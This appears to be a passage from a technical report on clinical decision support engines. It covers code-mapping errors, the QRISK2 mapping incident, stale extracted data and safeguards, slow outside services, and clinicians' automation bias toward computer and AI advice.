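| Low potassium | Laboratory results | Potassium in blood, serum or plasma | Potassium in urine | Millimoles per litre, final or corrected result |
| Severe kidney failure | Problem list, laboratory results | Diagnosis codes and kidney function results | Past kidney injury from which the patient has recovered | Unit present with every value |

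### Eleven reminders on two engines

Differences in mapping show up when two engines process the same patients. *Measuring agreement between decision support reminders* (Dixon, Simonaitis and colleagues, 2014) reports such a comparison at the Eskenazi Health clinics in Indianapolis, which already had rules written by local experts. A consortium had written its own versions of eleven reminders and ran them on an engine in Massachusetts. Whenever a patient of one of the three participating doctors arrived, a program summarized the record in a standard document with standard codes and sent it to the outside engine, which returned its reminders. The researchers later ran the local rules on the same visits.

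Over three months and 405 visits, the outside engine produced 965 reminders and the local rules 889. The totals are close, but the two systems differed greatly on individual reminders.

| Reminder | Both fired | Only outside engine | Only local rules | Neither | Agreement | Both fired, as share of visits where either did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye examination due (diabetes) | 204 | 12 | 8 | 181 | 95% | 91% |
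| Blood pressure due | 84 | 127 | 9 | 185 | 66% | 38% |
| Consider an ACE inhibitor (diabetes with kidney disease) | 12 | 34 | 44 | 315 | 81% | 13% |
| Consider an anti-clotting drug, but contraindications exist | 2 | 29 | 2 | 372 | 92% | 6% |

The blood pressure reminder had the simplest logic of the eleven but the worst agreement with the local rule. It was meant to fire when an adult had no reading in the past 12 months. The outside engine's list contained one LOINC code for systolic pressure, 8480-6, but the clinics stored their readings under 8459-0, the code for systolic pressure with the patient sitting. The engine therefore treated those patients as having no reading, and at 127 visits it produced a reminder when the local rule did not. The consortium later added more codes.

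This reminder gives advice when a reading is missing, so the missing code produced unnecessary messages that a doctor could notice. The thiazide rule needs a high reading, so the same missing code could stop it from giving advice in every clinic that measures patients sitting down.

Dixon and colleagues report "almost perfect" agreement for seven of the eleven reminders, using a statistic that adjusts for chance. If P is the share of visits on which the engines agreed, the adjusted figure is 2P − 1, so the blood pressure reminder's 0.664 becomes 0.33. But P also counts visits where neither engine fired, which are nearly all visits for a rare reminder, so the last reminder in the table reaches 92% agreement although the engines fired together at only two of 33 visits. The table's last column is more informative for judging a mapping.

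Not every difference was a coding error. One young man had received treatment for chest pain from a gunshot wound, and his record contained the code for angina, which is chest pain from poor blood supply to the heart. The outside engine counted angina as evidence of coronary artery disease and recommended aspirin, which makes bleeding more likely. The local rules did not count angina as strong evidence of the disease. The consortium's value set was medically defensible, but it did not fit the way that clinic had used the code.

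The two groups had also defined diabetes differently. The consortium relied on the problem list and excluded diabetes that occurs only in pregnancy. The local rules did not exclude it, and they also accepted hospital discharge codes or a prescription for a diabetes drug. The consortium's version would miss patients whose problem list omitted their diabetes, while the local version would recommend eye examinations for women who had had diabetes only in pregnancy.

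The study covered three doctors and simple rules, and it measured agreement between engines without establishing which was right. Still, it shows that experts who start from the same recommendation can write rules that select different patients.

### Drugs that do not reach the whole body

Unlike the blood pressure value set, which was too narrow, drug value sets are often too wide, because many drugs come in several forms and not all of them act on the whole body. In *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022) describe nine malfunctions from several US health care organisations. Most involved a value set that included eye drops, skin preparations or other locally acting forms alongside tablets and injections.

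In two cases, the extra codes stopped advice from appearing. One alert suggested treatment for smokers who were not taking any drug to help them quit. Its value set was a list of ingredients that correctly included varenicline, a tablet for quitting smoking. In 2021 the US regulator approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. When the spray entered the hospital's drug database, the software automatically added it to the value set, and smokers who used it for dry eyes no longer triggered the alert.

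Several organisations had alerts that suggested a beta blocker for patients with coronary artery disease. The alerts did not fire for heart patients who used timolol eye drops, a beta blocker treatment for glaucoma, as if these patients were already taking a beta blocker for their heart disease.

Other value sets caused false alarms. An alert recommended blood level checks for patients on cyclosporine, which suppresses the immune system after a transplant, but it also fired for people using cyclosporine eye drops. Another warned of heart rhythm problems from certain antibiotics even when the patient was using them only in the eyes. A third treated anaesthetic applied to the skin as if it had been injected. Value sets also caused errors in two tools that were not alerts. One recruited users of a hair-loss treatment to a study of blood pressure drugs because the treatment contains minoxidil,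 which is also a blood pressure drug. The other gave people priority for Covid-19 vaccination after steroid injections into a joint.

Staff discovered the faults differently depending on whether an alert appeared wrongly or failed to appear. Users exposed the three false alarms by typing comments such as "cyclosporine is eye drops!" when they closed the alert. The smoking alert did not appear, so users had nothing to comment on. That fault was found because one of the researchers saw a Facebook advertisement for the nasal spray and thought to check the value sets.

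Whether a duplicate-drug alert should fire when a patient takes the two drugs by different routes has to be decided drug by drug. One organisation's alert ignored such pairs, which makes sense for an antifungal shampoo and an antifungal tablet. But it also suppressed the warning when a doctor prescribed an injected blood thinner for a patient already taking one by mouth, a combination that can cause serious bleeding.

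Wright and colleagues recommend considering a route restriction even for drugs that currently come in only one form, since another may appear. Restricting the thiazide value set to whole-body forms, for example, would have no downside today. They also suggest an automatic notice whenever a known drug appears with a new route, and a search for value sets that contain both whole-body and local forms of the same drug, which are often wrong. The series doesn't measure how common such faults are, because the researchers selected the cases from their own collection.

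### The curly braces problem

Since each hospital's mapping takes this much work, it would help if hospitals could share finished rules. Arden Syntax was designed partly for this, and each rule in it is a separate file called a Medical Logic Module. The language standardises the logic but not how a module gets its data. The data query goes between curly braces, and the standard lets each institution decide what to write there.

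*Mapping the Entire Record* (Kraus, Toddenroth and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the line `glucose := READ {Glucose};` fetches a patient's blood glucose results and the next line calculates the trend of the latest three. The trend calculation would work at any hospital with Arden software, but the word in braces works only where someone has connected it to the right field. At another hospital, the braces might hold a database query or an internal item number. A hospital that receives a thiazide module would have to rewrite the text in braces for every diagnosis, reading, drug and test result. People who work with Arden call this the curly braces problem.

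The software may give little help in finding mistakes. The vendor Medexter states in *Connectors* that its data connections do not check whether the expression in the braces is valid, and that errors during execution go to a log file. A query that runs normally but fetches urine potassium instead of blood potassium would cause no error.

Kraus and colleagues worked on the problem at Erlangen University Hospital in Germany, which had used Arden modules in a surgical intensive care unit for years. Originally each query fetched one measurement. In 2017 the vendor of the unit's record software provided a new data interface, and the team changed the design:

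1. A program collects every measurement that any module might need and assembles them into one document per patient. At the time of the report, the document held 22 series of measurements, each with its times.
2. The document has the same sections as the tabs on the clinicians' screen, such as laboratory results or blood gas tests.
3. Each module reads the whole document, and the only detail it has to supply is the patient's case number.
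4. The module then picks out a measurement by its place on the screen. For example, `emr.bga.glucose` means the glucose value on the blood gas tab.

Fetching a fresh document took 1.6 seconds on average, which is slow for a waiting doctor, so the team also stored a copy of each patient's document and renewed it every two minutes. Reading the copy took 0.07 seconds. Modules that a clinician starts by hand normally use the copy, while modules triggered by new data use a fresh document because they need the latest value.

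The design had been in routine use for more than two years, and the team reports that clinicians could readily understand the names. Local mappings are kept in one place, so a programmer can correct the glucose mapping once for every module. The design makes rules easier to write and maintain in Erlangen but does little to help other hospitals use them, because `emr.bga.glucose` means nothing at a hospital with different tabs. The team's software could also select results by LOINC code, which would be easier for other hospitals to reuse, but local clinicians preferred the names they saw on the screen.

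### How far FHIR removes the problem

Arden Syntax 3.0 tackles the sharing problem by letting an author refer to standard FHIR data and standard value sets instead of writing a local query in braces. Grob, Hauptfeld and Adlassnig, in *Modernizing Clinical Decision Support*, state that the new version "finally addresses" the curly braces problem. All three worked at Medexter, which sells Arden software. HL7 first published version 3.0 in December 2023 as a standard for trial use. It was still at that stage on 1 July 2026, when Laakso (2026) announced a further trial-use edition in *STU Publication of Health Level Seven Arden Syntax for Medical Logic Systems*. Medexter's *AMIA 2022 Annual Symposium, Washington, D.C* explains that braces remain in the language so that old modules keep working. Installing the new version therefore does not automatically remove a hospital's local queries.

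FHIR represents a blood pressure as an "observation" with set places for its code, value, unit, time and status. A module can request it in the same way from any record that supports the format, so the builder no longer needs to know the vendor's table names. If the vendor has connected its own fields correctly, this removes most of the second step of the mapping procedure, finding where the record stores each fact.

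FHIR does not determine which code a clinic puts in the code field. In the Indianapolis comparison, which predates FHIR, the clinics' data travelled in a standard document with standard LOINC codes, but the blood pressure reminder still failed because the two sides used different LOINC codes. A FHIR query for 8480-6 would also miss a reading recorded under 8459-0.

FHIR also can't supply a fact that the record does not hold in usable form. Isabelle, Ip and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of 3 standards-based clinical decision support (CDS) tools*, built three tools with FHIR, CDS Hooks and HL7's Clinical Quality Language and tested them in a separate copy of the Epic record. Two concerned blood clots in emergency patients, and the third concerned scans for women with a history of breast cancer. The tools gave the correct response for 98%, 96% and 100% of patients, with 50 patients in each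 test.

Yet the team could not make two exclusions work reliably. The second tool was not meant for pregnant patients, but pregnancy was not always in the problem list. The third was not meant for women with stage 4 cancer, but the problem list did not record cancer stages accurately, so the team let the tool fire for all stages. The accuracy figures also come from favourable conditions, because staff had recreated each patient in the test system and entered the history in the matching sections. The test therefore shows that the standards can express the logic when the data are in the right places, but gives little information about records where they are not.

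Implementations of the same standard can still behave differently. *A Generic Transformation Approach for Complex Laboratory Data* describes a checking rule for laboratory reports that evaluated as true on two implementations of FHIR's query language and false on two others. Kraus and colleagues found that an Arden module that takes a series of glucose values directly from FHIR gets the numbers without their times, which FHIR keeps in a separate field, so the module cannot calculate a trend. A converter can recombine the values and times, but developers have to write one.

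FHIR is still worth using because it lets a builder concentrate on codes and clinical meaning instead of each vendor's file layout. A shared thiazide module would come with its value sets, but the receiving hospital would need to check them against its own charts and should budget for that check even when the vendor describes the module as ready to use.

### The QRISK2 incident

A mapping error in English general practice shows how long such faults can last and how much work they take to correct. The error involved QRISK2, a statistical model that estimates a person's risk of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years. Doctors applied a simple rule to its output. National guidance recommended offering a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, if the risk exceeded 10% and lifestyle changes had not worked or were unsuitable. Until 2014 the threshold was 20%.

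The company ClinRisk developed the QRISK2 calculator, and the software company TPP built it into SystmOne, the record system of about 2,600 practices. According to Digital Health News' *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016), TPP said that some clinical codes were missing from the tool before TPP integrated it, and that further errors arose in translating between the different versions of the British clinical codes that its system and QRISK2 used.

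According to NHS England's letter to practices, which the doctors' magazine Pulse reprinted as *In full*, TPP identified the errors in April 2016, and scores could have been wrong since 2009. The score could be wrong when SystmOne filled in the calculator from the patient's record, or when a practice used stored scores to search for patients at risk. The mapping errors did not affect the online calculator, or the result when a clinician cleared the form and typed in the details by hand.

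The fault was in the mapping, since the same formula gave correct results with correct inputs. The error may have lasted seven years because the calculator always produced a plausible percentage, the average difference between old and recalculated scores was fairly small, and doctors had no reason to retype facts the computer had already filled in. Comparing scores from typed and automatically filled inputs for a sample of patients would probably have exposed the problem.

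TPP asked doctors to stop using the calculator while it investigated. Pulse first reported the problem in May 2016, saying that practices were receiving lists of around 20 patients per partner, initially going back only to October 2015. The regulator, the MHRA, opened an investigation. The Department of Health told NHS bodies to pause new contracts with TPP but left existing ones in place, according to Digital Health News' *TPP contracts under review while QRisk2 issue is resolved* (2016).

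TPP then made new mappings with help from the MHRA and the Health and Social Care Information Centre, the NHS's data organisation, and the calculator went through external validation. On 9 June, MHRA (2016) confirmed the code mapping errors and announced the repair. It said patients' scores might have been too high or too low, and that the overall risk to the affected population was low.

TPP put the number of affected patients at 260,000 to 270,000, or about 100 per practice. That is a count of people whose records needed review. Most had scores that changed too little to affect treatment, and the main danger was to patients whose score had been on the wrong side of a threshold. NHS England's clinical directors set an order of priority for the reviews:

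1. Patients not on statins whose score had been below 20% and was now 20% or higher, or who had a condition that called for statins whatever the score.
2. Patients not on statins whose score had risen from below 10% to between 10% and 20%.
3. Patients on statins whose score had fallen from 10% or higher to below 10%.
4. Patients with untreated hypertension whose score had risen from below 20% to 20% or higher, since guidance used that figure in deciding on blood pressure drugs.

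Recalculation could not show what the correct score would have been at the time because it used current data. A rise might reflect the patient's age or a new illness rather than the error. The problem was worse for the third group because statins lower cholesterol, which is used to calculate the score, so a low score might mean that the drug was working. NHS England advised doctors to tell these patients that nobody knew their correct untreated score. The patients could then stay on the drug or try stopping it, with a yearly recalculation.

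Some patients had moved to practices that used other record systems, so TPP's lists would not reach their new doctors. The NHS data organisation traced these patients and contacted their new practices on 16 and 29 June.

TPP expected little work for practices, because staff could review most records without seeing the patient. Doctors' representatives disagreed. Grant Ingrams of the General Practitioners Committee's IT subcommittee told Pulse that rerunning the score was quick, but the doctor would need a consultation with the patient if the error had affected the original decision. The committee demanded compensation.

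NHS England's *Enhanced service specification* (2017) allowed practices to claim £6.50 for each affected patient, with funds provided by TPP. Claims for all 270,000 patients would have totalled about £1.75 million. Practices had until 31 May 2017 to review the records and claim payment, and until 31 October to start any treatment found to be needed. The October deadline was nearly 17 months after TPP had corrected the mapping.

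## Setting limits on how old the data may be

Even with a correct mapping, an engine can give wrong advice if its data describe the patient as they were yesterday. Data age is the time between a clinical event and the moment the engine shows advice that should reflect it. It is the sum of three delays:

- The charting delay lasts from the event until a person or a machine enters it in the record.
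- The copying delay lasts from that entry until the engine receives it.
- The display delay lasts from then until the clinician sees the advice.

Suppose a nurse draws blood at 09:00 on Monday, and the laboratory enters the potassium result at 11:00. A nightly extract finishes copying it at 03:00 on Tuesday, and a doctor sees advice based on it at 13:00. The delays are 2, 16 and 10 hours, so the data age is 28 hours.

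Real-time access by itself removes only the copying delay, here 16 hours, and not the two hours before the result reached the record. The display delay depends on when the engine applies its rules and how the advice reaches the clinician. If the engine runs when the clinician opens the chart, the display delay shrinks to seconds. But an engine with a live feed could still calculate its advice overnight, as ATHENA did from its nightly extract, or send it somewhere clinicians aren't looking.

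*A Pilot Study of Integrated Digital Tools at a School-Based Health Center* gives an example of a long display delay. The clinic received alerts from a digital tool, Health-E You, by email, outside its main record system. Staff usually read the responses at the end of the day, after the visits were over, and a nurse practitioner described finding some that needed urgent action.

### Late charting at Cincinnati Children's

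The charting delay is the hardest to shorten because it depends on how people work. *Data Challenges With Real-Time Safety Event Detection And Clinical Decision Support* (Kirkendall, 2019) describes its effects at Cincinnati Children's Hospital Medical Center, where researchers built a program that checks for errors when a pump feeds high-risk drugs continuously into a vein. The program compares the doctor's order, the nurse's entry in the medication administration record, and the pump's log of what the patient actually received. It can detect a mismatch within minutes of the data reaching the record.

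On a busy unit, a nurse may chart a dose long after giving it. Until the nurse charts it, the program has no record of the dose to compare, however fast its connection is.

Verbal orders cause the opposite problem, a false alarm. When a newborn in intensive care deteriorates, the doctor may tell the nurse to raise the dose of a drug already running and enter the order afterwards. The nurse's record of the new dose then comes before the order, so a correct dose looks like an error. The team therefore made the program wait 30 minutes after the nurse's entry and cancel the alert if the order appears in that time.

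During the 30-minute wait, a wrong dose can keep running without anyone being alerted. A shorter wait would produce more false alarms, and staff would lose confidence in the alerts. Kirkendall doesn't report how many errors the wait delays or how many false alarms it prevents, and notes that the best length may differ between units and hospitals, so the team's 30-minute compromise shouldn't be treated as a standard.

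Choosing the right time field is difficult because one entry can carry an action time (when the clinician says something happened), a file time (when someone saved it) and further times for each amendment. An engine needs the action time to judge the patient's condition and the file time to work out when the data became available. If a program uses the wrong one, the intervals it calculates will be too long or too short.

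The age of a laboratory result depends on which date is used. *Program for data extraction in primary health records* describes three possible dates for one result: when the doctor requested the test, when the laboratory analysed the sample, and when the answer arrived. The extraction program, Medrave 4, used the request date, but the researchers recommended the analysis date. If a patient gets a request form in March and gives blood in May, using the request date makes a new result look two months old.

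Converting data between formats can also corrupt timestamps. If a loading program keeps the date but drops the time of day, the engine can't determine whether a result came before or after the 03:00 extract. If the program reads universal time as local time, timestamps for events on the US East Coast shift by four or five hours, depending on the season.

Sometimes the record shows a treatment before the patient receives it. Doctors in Cincinnati often order intravenous feeding early in the day, and the order can become active immediately, but nurses don't start the new solution until the afternoon or evening. Other orders are never carried out. An early version of the hospital's program for detecting kidney injury counted drugs ordered instead of drugs given, and it overestimated the number of patients at risk. Similarly, an active prescription in the thiazide rule may be for tablets the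 patient hasn't collected yet.

Diagnoses probably have some of the longest charting delays, because somebody has to code them. Girardeau, Doods and colleagues (*Leveraging the EHR4CR platform to support patient inclusion in academic studies*, 2017) report that a diagnosis reached the data warehouse of a Paris teaching hospital only after a physician had coded it and the hospital had imported the code. They considered this a particular problem for studies that must enrol acutely ill patients at diagnosis.

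### Full and incremental loads

An extract that copies everything each time, called a full load, is simple but slow. An incremental load copies only what is new or changed since the last run. It is much faster, but the program needs a reliable way to recognise what is new.

A common way to copy new records each night is to store the highest record number already copied and request only records with higher numbers. If the source system gives a late entry a lower number, the program never retrieves it.

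VA's public health staff use a system called Praedico to watch for outbreaks. In *Public health surveillance in the U.S. Department of Veterans Affairs*, Lucero-Obusan, Oda and colleagues (2022) found that its daily incremental load missed some hospital admissions because of how the record assigned sequence numbers. A full extract of the inpatient files every weekend was meant to recover them, but some records still arrived a week or more late. For the 2019–20 influenza season, Praedico contained 7,018 of the 7,079 influenza hospitalisations in VA's data warehouse. Of the 61 missing cases, seven were patients in hospitals outside VA and 54 had record numbers that were out of order.

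Praedico also missed changes that staff made after it had copied a record. Two hospitalisations from the 2017–18 season were absent because staff added the influenza code after the copy. Five others, across the two seasons, stayed in Praedico as influenza cases after staff had deleted the code. Deletions are especially hard for an incremental load to detect, because a deleted record leaves nothing new to copy.

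The usual remedy is a lookback window, a set of recent records that the program re-reads to check for changes. Praedico's window for blood chemistry was 14 days in the daily load and 185 days in the weekend load. For outpatient prescriptions, it was the last 5,000 records in both loads. A wider window catches more amendments but leaves less time for copying new records. VA widened most of the windows, which reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

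VA's data warehouse finds changes by reading VistA's journal, a log of every change to the files. Praedico did not have permission to read the journal. For a builder who can get access to such a log, it is a better choice than a lookback window.

Most of Praedico's errors were rare. At 14 facilities, between 3 and 669 chemistry results per facility, out of 1.6 million to 12 million tests, were wrong because of later amendments. Errors this rare hardly affect a count of influenza cases, but they matter more to an advice engine, because laboratories often amend a result when the first value was wrong, and the engine may act on that first value.

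When the team compared 2018 records with the data warehouse, they found that Praedico lacked 98 million of 262 million outpatient prescription refills, about 38%. VA had to reload every facility's refill data from 2010 to 2019. An advice engine that relied on refills to identify current drugs could have treated many patients with missing refills as taking no thiazide.

A copy of the data can also lose earlier values. In Cincinnati, Kirkendall found that when a doctor modified an order, the reporting data kept only the new value, which looked like the original. A rule tested on such data runs on doses that a live engine would not have received at the time. The team found the fault only through close inspection and wrote patches to restore the earlier values.

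### How often a nightly copy is out of date

The calculation below is an illustration with assumed numbers. An extract finishes at 03:00, and the average clinic visit takes place ten hours later. For each patient, a fact that matters to the rule changes at a rate of 0.02 per day, or once every 50 days on average. If changes happen at random and at a steady rate, the chance that at least one has happened since the extract is

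P = 1 − exp(−λt / 24)

where λ is the daily rate of change and t is the number of hours since the extract. The term exp(−λt / 24) is the chance that nothing has changed.

| Situation | Hours since last good copy | Chance of stale data | Stale advisories out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract ran last night | 10 | 0.8% | 17 |
| One missed night | 34 | 2.8% | 56 |
| Two missed nights | 58 | 4.7% | 94 |

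The risk grows almost in proportion to the age of the data, so each missed nightly update adds nearly 40 stale advisories. Stale data don't always make the advice wrong. For example, the thiazide suggestion stays the same if a patient's potassium changes from 4.1 to 4.3.

The estimate is probably too low for a real clinic, because changes cluster around visits. Doctors order blood tests so that the results are ready for the visit. Patients make appointments because they feel worse, and other clinicians change their drugs around the same time. If one patient in ten has blood taken on the morning of the visit, 200 of the 2,000 advisories will lack that day's result, about twelve times the number in the first row.

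A hospital can measure how often its extracted data are out of date by the time of a visit. For a month of past visits, an analyst can use file times to count how often a relevant result, prescription or diagnosis entered the record between the extract and the visit. The analyst should count each data type separately, because a single average would hide changes in potassium results among the many diagnoses that did not change.

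### A low potassium result at 11:00

A patient with hypertension has a last recorded blood pressure of 152/94 and is not on a thiazide. The patient's potassium was 4.1 three weeks ago. The engine's data extract finished at 03:00.

At 09:30 a nurse draws blood for the afternoon appointment, and at 11:00 the laboratory reports a potassium of 2.9. This result reaches the record but not the engine's copy, which still has the old result of 4.1. When the doctor opens the chart at 14:00, the rule fires on the old result and suggests a thiazide.

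The engine has a potassium value with a valid code and unit, and the value was accurate when the laboratory reported it, so treating missing facts as "unknown" would not have helped. The doctor may notice the new result elsewhere in the record, but the advice makes that less likely if the doctor assumes the engine has already checked the potassium.

The next extract corrects the copy at 03:00, 13 hours after the doctor saw the advice. After that, the rule correctly does not fire for this patient, even when someone reruns it to investigate a complaint. To reconstruct the error, the hospital needs a log of the values the engine used and when it obtained them.

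### Safeguards and what they cost

Each type of data needs two limits, one on the age of the fact itself and one on the time since the engine last checked the source. In the example, a clinician might accept a three-week-old potassium result if nothing newer existed. The error arose because the engine had last checked for newer results 11 hours earlier. The limits below are examples for the thiazide rule, and clinicians at each hospital would have to choose their own.

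| Fact | Longest time since last check | Oldest acceptable fact | Action past either limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension diagnosis | 7 days | No limit | Notify the support team |
| Blood pressure | 5 minutes | Today's visit | Ask for a new reading |
| Current medicines | 5 minutes | List reviewed in the past 6 months | Ask the clinician to check the list |
| Potassium | 5 minutes | 3 months | Suggest checking potassium first |

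Strict limits on data age either suppress useful advice or require the data to be copied more often. Lucero-Obusan and colleagues report that copying every data type more often would have needed more network capacity than VA had, although Praedico could fetch selected types more often. The copying schedule also doesn't reliably show how old the data are. VA sends some emergency and urgent care data to a national surveillance platform every hour, but the data take four to five hours to become available there.

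A visible "data as of" time helps the clinician judge how far to trust the advice. It should show when the system last successfully checked the facts behind that advice, for example "Potassium 4.1 on 12 May, results checked today at 03:00". The time the program drew the screen is useless because it always looks current. If laboratory results and medicines load separately, the message should show both times or the older one. This safeguard is easy to build, but it takes up screen space and depends on a busy clinician reading it. It probably helps most when the doctor already knows that the patient had blood taken that morning.

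In a live re-check, the engine queries the source system for a few critical facts just before it shows the advice. For the thiazide rule, these would be the latest potassium and the current medicines. In the example, the re-check would find the potassium result of 2.9 and cancel the suggestion.

Re-checking data adds load to the live system and causes a short wait. *Autonomic care platform for optimizing query performance* describes an infection and antibiotic system in the intensive care unit of Ghent University Hospital, where every request for a patient's clinical values triggers a burst of queries. An engine can limit this load by re-checking only the facts that could make the advice dangerous, and only when a rule is about to fire.

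Re-checking the data only before a rule fires prevents wrong suggestions but not missed ones. If the old copy still lists a thiazide the patient stopped this morning, the rule doesn't fire, so no re-check takes place and the patient gets no advice. For most thiazide patients, a missed suggestion can wait until the next visit, but a rule that warns about a dangerous result needs live data from the start.

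Record counts and loading alerts help detect a failed or incomplete copy. Each of Praedico's extract files has a header and a trailer, and if either is missing, the system deletes the file and extracts it again. The system also raises an alert if the number of records going into any stage of loading differs from the number coming out. Staff take manual samples and investigate totals outside the expected range. About 0.01% of files fail and cannot be extracted again in time for use that day.

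Comparing record counts within the loading process can't reveal a record that the extract program never requested. That may be why millions of refills were missing from Praedico despite its many checks, although the evaluation doesn't give the cause. The team found the gap by comparing Praedico with the data warehouse record by record. Such comparisons need repeating, because almost no drug administration records were missing in 2019, but about 3.3% were missing at the 2020 check.

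Someone also needs to answer alarms before the clinic opens. The number of records falls at weekends and on public holidays, so the expected range should depend on the day. Otherwise, staff will get used to ignoring the alarm. Counting each data type and site separately is better than using one total, because a hospital that loses all its potassium results may see only a small drop in the total.

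The most drastic safeguard is to withhold all advice when a load fails. In the illustration, a missed night makes 56 of 2,000 advisories stale. Withholding all 2,000 would prevent those 56 but also block 1,944 that were based on current data. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong suggestion does compared with a missed one. For an eye examination, a reminder based on old data is usually better than none. For a drug suggestion that depends on potassium, the engine should withhold the advice unless a live re-check succeeds.

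The engine can make this choice rule by rule if its knowledge base records which data each rule needs. For example, when only the laboratory load fails, the engine stops the thiazide suggestion but continues the eye examination reminder. The screen must then show that the thiazide advice is unavailable and why. Praedico shows users a banner at the top of the screen when a large extract fails and lists smaller problems on a status page.

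### When an outside service answers slowly

An engine outside the record can have current data and still return its advice late. *New Performance Measurement Framework for Realizing Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support* counts computer processing time and up-to-date information as separate parts of timeliness. A slow reply lengthens the display delay and can also stop the clinician from using the record at all.

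*Assessing the Safety of Custom Web-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2019) describes how this happened in the primary care network of the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, which treats more than 200,000 children a year at 33 sites. The hospital had added its own advice modules to the Epic record. One of them sent each child's immunisation history to an outside web service, which worked out the advice.

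The developers updated the immunisation service without realising that each analysis now took much longer. When the clinics were busiest, the server became overloaded but did not fail outright, so the record software kept waiting for replies. When clinicians tried to close a chart during the wait, a fault in a component of the workstation's operating system froze the whole record software. The outage lasted two hours. The record itself had not changed, and a complete failure of the immunisation service would have done less damage.

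In another incident, nearly all the custom modules were unavailable for three hours because the record software requested their code from servers that were not ready. The rest of the software kept working.

A new feature in the record can create a timing problem even when the outside services are no slower than before. In June 2016 the hospital introduced a feature that let clinicians sign off a visit from their message inbox. The feature quickly opened the chart, ran its checks and closed the chart. For some patients, the outside services could not reply in time, so a module tried to save information from a form it had not yet displayed. Clinicians got an error message, and the record program had to close. Developers struggled to reproduce the fault because it depended on how quickly the record and the services responded at the time. The hospital withdrew the feature for 52 days, until the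 developers had fixed it.

The two serious outages at the hospital totalled five hours in nine years, and failures of the record system unrelated to the advice modules had a much larger effect. However, the hospital's reporting system logged a major incident only after at least five users had complained, so brief slowdowns would have been easy to miss, even though the researchers also examined the program code and interviewed staff.

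The main protection is a time limit after which the record software cancels the request and lets the clinician carry on. In Philadelphia the danger came from a request that stayed open, so showing a message on the screen would not have been enough without also cancelling the request cleanly. A short limit keeps the record software responsive but loses more advice at busy times, when the service is slowest. The software also has to discard a late reply if the clinician has moved on to another patient or has already signed the order.

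Developers can test the limit by deliberately slowing the service, since a test that only switches it off would have missed the Philadelphia fault. Once the system is in use, the hospital should record how long each reply takes and how many requests time out, because the number of alerts can look normal even when every clinician is waiting eight seconds for each one.

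## Designing pop-up advice and guarding against over-reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the computer raised no alert. Alert fatigue is the opposite failure, in which clinicians have seen so many irrelevant alerts that they close the next one unread. For example, a doctor with automation bias might order a suggested thiazide for a patient whose potassium is 2.9, while one with alert fatigue might order the drug despite a correct warning about the potassium.

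Design changes that make clinicians less likely to ignore advice can also make them rely on it too much. A more forceful pop-up gets more attention, but clinicians may also follow it more often when it is wrong.

### Wrong alerts and missing alerts in a prescribing experiment

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested both forms of automation bias with simulated drug alerts of the kind a rule-based engine produces. They asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine fictional patients. Each patient's list contained one drug that was dangerous for that patient. A pharmacist rated five of the nine errors as serious and one as potentially lethal.

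The students saw no alerts for three of the patients. For another three, the dangerous drug triggered an alert. For the remaining three, a safe drug triggered an alert but the dangerous drug did not.

| Alerts | Students missed the dangerous drug | Students left out the safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts prevented most of the errors, but students with wrong alerts did much worse than students with none. The researchers had told them that the alerts were sometimes wrong and that they should always check the built-in drug reference, which each alert linked to. Interruptions and longer drug lists did not significantly affect automation bias.

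The percentages would probably differ among practising doctors, because few of the students had any training in electronic prescribing and no real patient was at risk. The 77.8% may also overstate the effect of a missing alert alone, because a false alert about another drug could have distracted the students from the dangerous one.

A later experiment suggests how alerts cause these errors. In 2019, Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi found that participants checked prescriptions less when they had alerts, and that less checking was associated with more errors when the alerts were wrong. But more checking would not prevent every error. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues cite experiments outside medicine in which people looked at all the information they needed and still followed incorrect advice.

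### Wrong readings of electrocardiograms

Electrocardiogram machines often print a computer's interpretation beside the tracing. This software has traditionally applied written criteria to measurements of the tracing, so it is closer to an advice engine than to a learned model.

In a trial that Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti published in 2003, 67.7% of physicians agreed with a wrong computer interpretation, while 34.6% reached the same wrong answer without seeing it. The computer therefore roughly doubled the rate of this error, and about half of the agreement would have occurred anyway. Chan and colleagues cite this trial but give the rate without the computer as 33.1%, which is actually the difference between the two rates.

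Wrong computer advice can change the treatment doctors recommend without significantly changing how they interpret a test. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009), 105 residents (doctors in specialist training) received a short case and one electrocardiogram. Some copies carried a false computer reading of acute ischaemia, a sudden shortage of blood to the heart muscle. The false reading did not significantly change how the residents interpreted the electrocardiogram, but 30% of those who saw it recommended a procedure to reopen or bypass the heart's arteries, compared with 10% of those who did not. A hospital that checks only whether doctors agree with its engine could miss this effect. The experiment used only one electrocardiogram, so the size of the effect may differ with others.

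The same problem occurs in routine care. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* examined 988 patients in Swedish primary care whose ECG machine had reported either of these rhythm disorders, which raise the risk of stroke. The computer was wrong for 89 patients. Physicians failed to correct 36 of these readings (40%), and 12 patients received blood thinners inappropriately. The researchers worked from patient records, which may not show every correction.

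### Experiments with learned models

The experiments on learned models mostly measure how clinicians respond to advice they believe comes from such a model. Researchers usually write or select the incorrect advice themselves, so the results do not show how often a working model errs.

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists. The drop was smaller but still large among very experienced radiologists, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

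A 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, compared doctors trained in AI who received error-free advice from a language model with others whose advice contained errors. According to the healthcare newsletter AI-Rx, diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% with error-free advice and 14 percentage points lower with advice that contained errors. Both groups had AI advice, so the difference does not show how accurate the doctors would have been without it.

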